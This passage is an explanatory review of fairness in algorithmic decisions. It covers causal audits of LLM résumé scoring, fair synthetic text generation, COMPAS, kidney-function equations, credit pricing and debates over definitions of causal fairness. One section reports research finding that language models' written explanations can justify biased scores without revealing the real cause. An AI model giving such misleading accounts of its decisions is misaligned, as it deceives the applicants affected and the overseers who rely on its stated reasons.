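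The researchers class education and experience as job-relevant qualifications, and name and state as demographic proxies. They then calculate path-specific effects. Let s(g, q, p) be the average score for people of sex g if their qualifications were those they would have as sex q and their proxies those they would have as sex p, where 0 means female and 1 means male. The effects are

total = s(1, 1, 1) − s(0, 0, 0)

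direct = s(1, 0, 0) − s(0, 0, 0)

through qualifications = ½ [s(1, 1, 0) − s(1, 0, 0) + s(1, 1, 1) − s(1, 0, 1)]

through proxies = ½ [s(1, 0, 1) − s(1, 0, 0) + s(1, 1, 1) − s(1, 1, 0)]

The last three add up to the total. The formulas for qualifications and proxies each average over the two possible orders of change. Nobody can observe a mixed case such as s(1, 0, 1), so the method estimates it by predicting scores from the recorded variables and reweighting people to resemble the imagined group.

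These are the results for software developers when four models scored text résumés from 0 to 100 (positive numbers favour men, and the figures are rounded):

| Model | Total | Through qualifications | Through proxies | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 2.8 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.2 | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 2.7 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

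GPT-4o-mini gave men and women almost the same average score, so an auditor who checked only averages would find no problem. But men gained 1.6 points through education and experience, and the other two routes offset that gain.

The researchers ran 120 such tests, covering sex and race, five occupations, and résumés supplied as text, images, or images with a photograph. Both qualifications and proxies had a detectable effect in 53 tests. Only qualifications had a detectable effect in six tests, and only proxies in another six. In six more, direct and indirect effects cancelled out. Photographs increased the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, adding artificial photographs raised the advantage a model gave male construction labourers from 0.1 points to 7.4.

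The direct effects are hard to interpret when there is no photograph. The researchers found a direct effect in 49 of 80 such tests and concluded that the models infer sex or race from the résumé and use it. But, as with COMPAS, the effect may only reflect details missing from the graph. The method sorts names into a few broad types and states into four regions, so it probably counts the influence of any finer detail as direct.

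A first name also nearly determines sex, so separating their effects depends on the few men with typically female names. For accountants, Gemini's estimated direct effect favours men by 5.3 points, while its proxy effect favours women by 6.2. Large, opposite estimates like these may mean that the method can't separate the two effects. Their sum, about one point in women's favour, is probably more reliable than either estimate alone.

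The researchers chose how to divide the variables into qualifications and proxies, and they call their division one plausible version, saying that others may suit different jobs or legal systems. Someone who thinks women lose years of experience because employers penalise motherhood could classify experience as a forbidden proxy, which would change the verdict on GPT-4o-mini without changing any of its scores. The rugby captain's line fits neither set, because these résumés contain no clubs or hobbies. *PopResume* makes a causal audit possible by reducing each résumé to a handful of variables, but this leaves out much of what makes free text difficult.

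### Controlling what a model writes

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies path-specific effects to text that a model writes. In the main example, an analyst needs fictional job applicants to test an employment service. She gives a language model each applicant's sex and age and asks for a story that includes education, employment and salary. Without intervention, the model might give women lower salaries because of stereotypes, or because women really do earn less.

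The method doesn't change the model. It takes the choice of these facts away from it, in five steps:

1. A language model identifies the variables in the request.
2. The method estimates from survey data how those variables are related in the population.
3. It obtains a causal graph, either from a library or from a language model's proposal.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove, and the method adjusts the population data accordingly.
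5. It draws a set of facts from the adjusted data and tells the model to write a story around them.

The adjustment preserves people's ranks. If the user removes every effect of sex, a woman who earns more than 70% of comparable women gets the salary of a man who earns more than 70% of comparable men. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, men and women of the same age then have the same distribution of education, employment and salary.

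In the fourth step, the user can make exceptions for business necessity by listing variables that justify a difference. The method keeps any path from sex to the outcome that passes through at least one of them. If she lists education, sex may affect salary through education, whether education affects salary directly or through employment. The method still removes sex's direct effect on salary and its effect through employment alone. If she lists employment, she should normally list education too, because sex influences education, which influences employment. Otherwise, the data may not determine the permitted effect without stronger assumptions. The researchers say that these exceptions require expertise and attention to the people affected.

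The researchers tested four models on three US surveys and an invented population. When they removed every effect, the average gap between groups in final outcomes, such as low pay or diabetes, fell from 6.6 percentage points to 0.5. In the invented population, the gap in the share of people earning under $50,000 was 9.3 points. Removing every effect except those through education reduced it to about 4 points.

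One result is less convincing. Removing only the indirect effects that bypass education should have reduced the total indirect effect, because some of it runs through employment alone. Instead, the total averaged 7.3 points, compared with 7.0 in the original population.

The method also needs representative population data and a correct graph. When five language models proposed graphs for 12 small examples, the best, ChatGPT 6 Astra, matched the researchers' version 85% of the time. Some of its mismatches were reasonable alternatives, such as having the type of employer determine working hours rather than the reverse.

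The stories reported the chosen facts correctly at least 98.7% of the time, but the model invented everything else. In one published example, the method specified a woman aged 60 to 74 who had some college education, a part-time job and a salary under $25,000. The model named her Martha, gave her a love of gardening and made her a library assistant. One story doesn't show a pattern, but other models infer sex from details like hobbies and job titles. The experiments didn't cover résumé screening, where the applicant's facts are real and an employer can't replace them with adjusted ones.

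### Are a model's stated reasons the real ones?

A US lender must name the factors that actually led to a refusal, and EU law can entitle people to an explanation of how a company used their data. A company that uses a language model to make decisions could ask the model to explain them.

Tan and colleagues tested whether asking models for an explanation first makes their decisions fairer. They reran their comparisons, requiring two or three sentences of explanation before each verdict or score. The average gap in win rates between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points, and the corresponding gap in how often groups got the top score rose from 6.3 to 7.2. Some models became fairer and others less fair, with no statistically clear direction overall.

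The experiment's design shows how the explanations could mislead, though it didn't test whether they were true. All versions of a résumé had the same qualifications, so if one scored lower than another and the explanation given was thin experience, that explanation would leave out whatever made the difference. An applicant who sees only her own result couldn't detect this, especially if her experience really is thin. Tan and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and others, who found that a model's written reasoning can justify a biased answer without revealing its cause.

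A right to reasons is therefore worth little if the company can satisfy it by passing on whatever the model writes. Changing the résumé and running the same model again gives better evidence. If an applicant's score rises when "Tamil" becomes "Mandarin" in her list of languages, that line affected her score, whatever explanation she was given. This is close to what the EU Court of Justice said might be enough, which is telling a person how different data would have changed the result. But someone has to think of the right change to test, and few people would think of testing *Fachkraft*.

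## Who gains and who loses when inputs are restricted?

Restricting a model's inputs takes information away from the decision-maker. The usual aim is to protect a group that the information would count against, but sometimes the information would have counted in the group's favour, and leaving it out hurts that group.

### When ignoring sex hurts women

COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, took no account of sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compared the scores with how often defendants reoffended. Among defendants with a score of seven, over 60% of men reoffended, but under 50% of women did. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and a similar difference appeared across the range of scores.

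Suppose a court detains a defendant when

chance of reoffending ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing a crime

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain only people who are more than 50% likely to commit one. A court that detains everyone with a risk score of seven, regardless of sex, will detain women who fall below that limit. If it took sex into account, it could release those women. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that it could then detain fewer people with the same benefit to public safety.

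One recommendation is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where they help, and then apply the same risk threshold to everyone. On this view, equal treatment means treating people with the same risk the same way.

The argument is harder to apply to race. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests will overstate Black defendants' risk, and including race as an input may help it reproduce the overstatement. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which seem less prone to it. The same problem could affect sex, since women's lower arrest rates might partly reflect how police treat them. Predicting arrests more accurately is fairer only if the arrest records reflect what people actually did.

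### A bank that lends to nobody

An example in *Protecting the Protected Group* shows that ignoring group membership can hurt everyone involved. A bank knows each applicant's group and one yes-or-no fact about her. The four combinations are equally common, and these are the shares who repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact absent | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fact present | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose a fact is a bad sign in group A and a good one in group B. Having children might be such a fact, because it goes with longer working hours for men and shorter ones for women.

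Suppose 1,200 people apply, and the bank gains $200 from each loan that is repaid and loses $300 on each default. A loan is worth making only if the applicant's chance of repaying is above 60%. If the bank knows both facts about each applicant, it lends to 600 people, half of each group. Of these, 400 repay and 200 default, for a profit of $20,000. If the bank isn't allowed to use group, every applicant seems to have a 50% chance of repaying. It would lose an average of $50 per loan, so it lends to nobody.

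The result depends on where the average falls relative to the bank's limit. In the original loan example, 80% of all applicants repay and the lender requires 75%, so a lender with no information would approve everyone:

| Inputs allowed | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Defaults in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 450 | 250 | about 13 |
| Postcode | 460 | 140 | 42 |
| None | 500 | 500 | 150 |

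Banning savings but leaving postcode would give group B 110 fewer loans. Banning both would give group B 250 more loans than it would get from a lender that uses savings, but about 138 of those 250 borrowers would default. Whether group B gains from banning both depends on how much a default hurts the borrower.

Some real restrictions also seem to have backfired. *Protecting the Protected Group* cites 2016 research by Doleac and Hansen on "ban the box" policies, which stop US employers from seeing applicants' criminal records. The policies reduced minorities' chances of getting a job, perhaps because employers who couldn't see a record used race to guess who had one. The paper also cites a 2017 newspaper report that the gap between men's and women's insurance premiums widened after the EU court banned pricing by sex.

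### Taking race out of a kidney test

Removing race from a common US medical formula had the opposite effect. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from her age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product that comes from muscle. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that a widely used 1999 equation added race because Black people were thought to have more muscle on average, a belief the paper calls a misconception. The equation gave a Black patient a higher estimate than anyone else with the same blood test, age and sex, so her kidneys looked healthier.

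In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls below 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that the race term in the estimate could make Black patients reach that point later, which could delay their treatment. In June 2022 the national transplant network required race-neutral estimates for new registrations, but this rule did not help Black patients already on the list.

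*Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* measured what happened when the US military's health system applied a race-free equation from 2021 to its patients. Lower estimates mean worse kidney function:

| Estimate | Change in number of Black adults | Change in number of other adults |
|---|---|---|
| 45–59 | +74.4% | −32.3% |
| 30–44 | +37.8% | −28.1% |
| 20–29 | +12.4% | −24.9% |
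| Under 20 | +32.6% | −28.4% |

Among adults whom at least one of the two equations classed as having moderate to severe kidney disease, 46% of Black adults (3,008) and 44% of others (12,147) changed category.

So most of the people who changed category were not Black. Removing the race term from the old equation would not have changed their estimates, but the new equation is a different formula for everyone. It gives Black patients lower estimates of kidney function and other patients higher ones. Some Black patients can therefore join the transplant list sooner, while some other patients will have to wait longer. A lower estimate isn't purely an advantage, because doctors also use it to decide whether to adjust a patient's medication. The counts show who changed category, but researchers would have to measure kidney function directly to find out whose estimate became more accurate.

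Including sex in COMPAS would have helped women by lowering their risk scores, whereas including race in the kidney equation raised Black patients' estimates of kidney function, which delayed their care. If race was only a rough guide to muscle, a better measurement could replace it. Since 2012, doctors have had an equation that also uses cystatin C, a second substance in the blood.

### Testing prices instead of inputs

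In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that regulators should stop judging credit models by their inputs and test the prices they produce. She used mortgage applications from a dataset held by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston to simulate a lender that predicts default with machine learning and sets its prices accordingly. In the version described in *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (Gillis 2023), the model learned from 2,000 past customers and then made predictions for 2,000 new ones.

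Gillis considered three rules: leave out protected attributes, leave out their proxies too, or allow only inputs from an approved list. She concludes that all three fail. With so many correlated features, nobody can rule out that the model is taking race into account, and including protected attributes can reduce disparities.

Her distinction between two kinds of biased input helps to explain why. Some inputs accurately record an unfair world, such as a woman's income when employers underpay women. Others describe the person wrongly. Suppose many people in group B borrow from small lenders that don't report to credit agencies, so their credit files are thin even though they repay reliably (the figures are invented):

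| Applicants with thin files | Number | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 55% |
| Group B | 100 | 85% |
| Both | 300 | 65% |

A lender that requires 75% and doesn't know anyone's group refuses all 300 applicants. If it could use group, it would approve the 100 from group B. US law forbids using group, but the lender could lawfully get much the same benefit by buying rent payment records, if those records showed which applicants with little credit history were reliable.

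An approved list could rule out this solution. Gillis warns that broad limits on inputs can entrench the exclusion of people whom lenders have traditionally turned away. In 2019, 7.1 million US households had no bank account, and Black and Latino households were more than twice as likely as the average household to lack one. A lender limited to conventional banking records would learn little about these people.

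The simulation is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. The mortgage data didn't record defaults, so Gillis simulated them by modelling which applications lenders had rejected and scaling the results to match published default rates. If the lenders had rejected some Black applicants unfairly, that unfairness would appear in the simulation as default risk.

Under her proposal, a regulator would run a lender's model on a set of borrowers. The regulator could then check whether similar borrowers pay similar prices and whether a new pricing method widens existing price gaps. This avoids arguing over every feature, but the regulator still has to decide which borrowers are similar. If two applicants count as similar only when they have the same savings, the test will not detect price gaps that come from savings, so the dispute over using savings as an input becomes one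 over whether similar borrowers must have the same savings.

### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, make a more general case against causal definitions of fairness. They divide the definitions into two families. One limits how decisions differ between groups among people who would have the same outcome. An example is counterfactual equalised odds:

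D ⊥ A | Y(1)

where D is the decision, A is the group and Y(1) is what would happen if the person received a favourable decision. For a college, this means that applicants who would graduate if admitted must have the same admission rate in every group, and so must applicants who wouldn't graduate.

The other family limits the effect of group membership on the decision. It includes counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness.

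The paper shows that both families usually lead to policies that are strongly Pareto dominated. This means that another policy, with no more places to give out, is better according to every stakeholder. Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 150 college places. Half of each group has high test scores. In group A, 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would graduate, and in group B the figures are 70% and 30% (all invented). Compare these two policies:

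| Policy | Admitted from group B | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | 50 | 85 |
| 90 high scorers from A, 50 high and 10 low scorers from B | 60 | 110 |

Someone who wants more graduates and someone who wants more students from group B would both prefer the second policy to the lottery, so it strongly dominates the lottery.

The paper's own example has 100,000 imaginary applicants, of whom a third belong to a group with fewer educational opportunities, and places for half of them. If admitted, someone with the average preparation for that group has a 50% chance of graduating, compared with 73% for her counterpart in the other group. The college sees only race and a test score. It values admitting an applicant with record x at

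u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × T

where T is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and λ is the extra weight they get. At the paper's setting of λ = 1/4, an applicant from that group with a 50% chance of graduating counts as much as someone else with a 75% chance.

Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best admissions policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy would have admitted more disadvantaged students and produced more graduates.

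They then proved that, under mild conditions, this happens for all but a vanishingly small share of possible populations. An efficient policy admits people above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one group's cut-off determines the other's. Counterfactual equalised odds imposes two conditions, one for future graduates and one for everyone else, and only by coincidence would a single adjustable cut-off satisfy both. The proof assumes that applicants' values of u are spread out smoothly, so it doesn't cover a lender whose only input is whether someone has savings.

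Unlike the other definitions, counterfactual predictive parity is sometimes compatible with an efficient policy, though not in the admissions example. It requires only that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted.

### Why one definition requires a lottery

In the admissions example, counterfactual fairness requires the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever her score. Path-specific fairness has the same effect if the college does not allow race to affect decisions through educational opportunities and test scores.

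To see why, suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 90% chance. The definition requires that such an applicant's chance would still be 90%, on average, if her race had been different. She might then have had any score, because the same score can come from different mixtures of opportunity, preparation and luck. Since no score gives a chance above 90%, the average can be 90% only if every score in the other group gives exactly 90%. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in her own group must have that chance too. All applicants must therefore have the same chance, which has to be 50% because the college has places for half of them.

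Adding a feature that race doesn't affect, such as age, wouldn't help much. The college could then favour older or younger applicants, but still couldn't use test scores.

This argument depends on uncertainty about what each person's record would have been. In the credit-score version of the loan example, being in group B lowers an applicant's savings by exactly four points, so the lender can work out each applicant's counterfactual savings and treat applicants differently without violating the definition. The paper acknowledges that a fixed effect like this avoids the lottery, but describes it as unusual. Fixed effects do seem unusual for test scores, and probably for savings too.

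### What the stakeholders are assumed to want

The Pareto argument assumes that all stakeholders want more graduates. They may disagree about λ, but λ can't be negative, and they must all rank applicants from the same group in the same order. The example also assumes that everyone admitted attends and that the mix of students doesn't affect anyone's chance of graduating.

These assumptions fit many college administrators, but not someone who thinks it is wrong to judge applicants by race even if everyone benefits. They also don't fit someone who would rather admit a student who has had few opportunities than a better-prepared student from the same group. Neither has to prefer the policy that dominates.

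That policy may also be illegal, because it can use race to predict graduation and set a different cut-off for each group. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions a year after the paper appeared, so a US college that wanted to avoid a lottery could not simply adopt the policy.

Nilforoshan and colleagues still want to use causal reasoning to predict what each policy would do, with people's preferences about diversity stated openly as part of the goal. This requires reliable estimates of effects and a way to find out what people want.

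### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Researchers also dispute whether the strictest causal definition of fairness adds anything to requiring equal rates across groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that it adds very little. If a prediction uses only background factors that are unrelated to group, its distribution must be the same in every group. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions under which the distributions match.

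The converse claim, that any prediction satisfying demographic parity is also counterfactually fair, is more controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter argue for it by defining the prediction itself as the background factor. Changing someone's group then leaves her prediction unchanged, as counterfactual fairness requires.

In the loan example, the lender used a causal graph to work out that the applicant who scored 16 would have scored 25 in group A. It could have got the same answer by adding nine points, the gap between the group averages, to every group B score. If this always worked, a lender that permitted no influence from group membership would not need a graph.

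Rosenblatt and Witter tested a similar shortcut on the law school data. It finds each student's position within her own group and gives her the grade at that position among all students. Two versions of the shortcut had typical errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the causal method that inferred students' knowledge. The causal method that used noise terms had the lowest error, 0.908, but its predictions still differed between groups. Both versions of the shortcut kept students in the same order within each group, while the causal methods reordered them considerably.

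Silva (2024), who helped to devise counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a quantity invented to fit a prediction is not a real fact about a person, and gives a counterexample in which the shortcut fails. In a simpler version, suppose cautious people do better than average in group A, while bold people do better than average in group B. A lender approves everyone who is above their own group's average. Half of each group gets a loan, so demographic parity holds. But every cautious person in group A would have been refused in group B, so the lender is not counterfactually fair to any of them.

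The lender's records can't rule this out, because nobody appears in them as a member of both groups. The shortcut gives the right answer only under the causal assumption that a person would hold the same position in either group.

Silva is right about the definitions. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result depends on being free to choose the causal model, and that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness when the model is fixed. But their result still matters in practice, because many applications assume a single noise term that works the same way in both groups. Under that assumption, an elaborate causal method may do little more than equalise the groups' predictions, and a lender using one should expect the usual objections to demographic parity. The equivalence also doesn't extend to path-specific definitions, so a lender that allows group membership to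 influence decisions through savings still needs a causal graph.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) takes a middle position. It shows that counterfactual fairness matches different statistical measures depending on how the data arose. If race affects whether police record a crime but not whether someone commits it, counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity. If a bank's data cover only people who chose to become its customers, and that choice depended on their group and finances, counterfactual fairness matches calibration, also called predictive parity. These results assume that group has no real effect on the outcome, so they don't cover the loan example, where group affects repayment through savings.

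### Is a fair process owed anyway?

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still object to using sex in a reoffending score. A man who scores a seven might go to jail when a woman with the same record would go home. He can't change his sex, and he may think the court owes him a judgment based on his own conduct, even if using sex means the court detains fewer people overall.

But the woman has a complaint about process too. If the score leaves out sex, the court still judges her by statistics about other people, most of whom may be men. Leaving sex out changes which group the court compares her with, but it doesn't make the judgment more individual. So if a fair process matters whatever its consequences, the court has a reason to look beyond outcomes, but it still needs another way to decide which process is fair.

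Judging by outcomes has its own difficulties, because a regulator can misjudge what people need. In another example from *Protecting the Protected Group*, everyone benefits equally from a loan, but the regulator counts only loans to people who repay. It requires the bank to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group. Suppose each group has 2,100 applicants:

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
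|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers | 1,225 | 700 |
| Good borrowers approved before the rule | 1,050 (6 in 7) | 700 (all) |
| All loans before the rule | 1,400 | 700 |
| All loans after the rule | 1,400 | 600 |

The bank could meet the rule by approving more people in the advantaged group, but the remaining applicants in that group are poor risks. Turning away 100 good borrowers from the disadvantaged group is cheaper. The paper proves that such a rule can't hurt the worse-off group if the regulator has correctly identified that group, but in this case the regulator's measure identified the wrong one.

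Corbett-Davies and Goel note that applying the same risk limit to everyone makes sense only if mistakes do about the same harm to everyone. Detaining one person may do more harm than detaining another, and a loan can affect a whole neighbourhood. They accept that a bank might set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

Even a correct prediction may be a poor reason to refuse someone a loan. Silva discusses a business owner who is more likely to fail because local people are prejudiced against his ethnic group. Lending to him despite that risk could leave him in debt, but refusing would disadvantage him because of other people's prejudice. Silva suggests that governments or charities could cover part of the loss if the business fails, or that tax incentives could encourage banks to lend. A public guarantee could also help the 138 extra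 borrowers in group B who would default if the lender ignored both savings and postcode. Many of them would be better off without the loan if they had to repay it all themselves.
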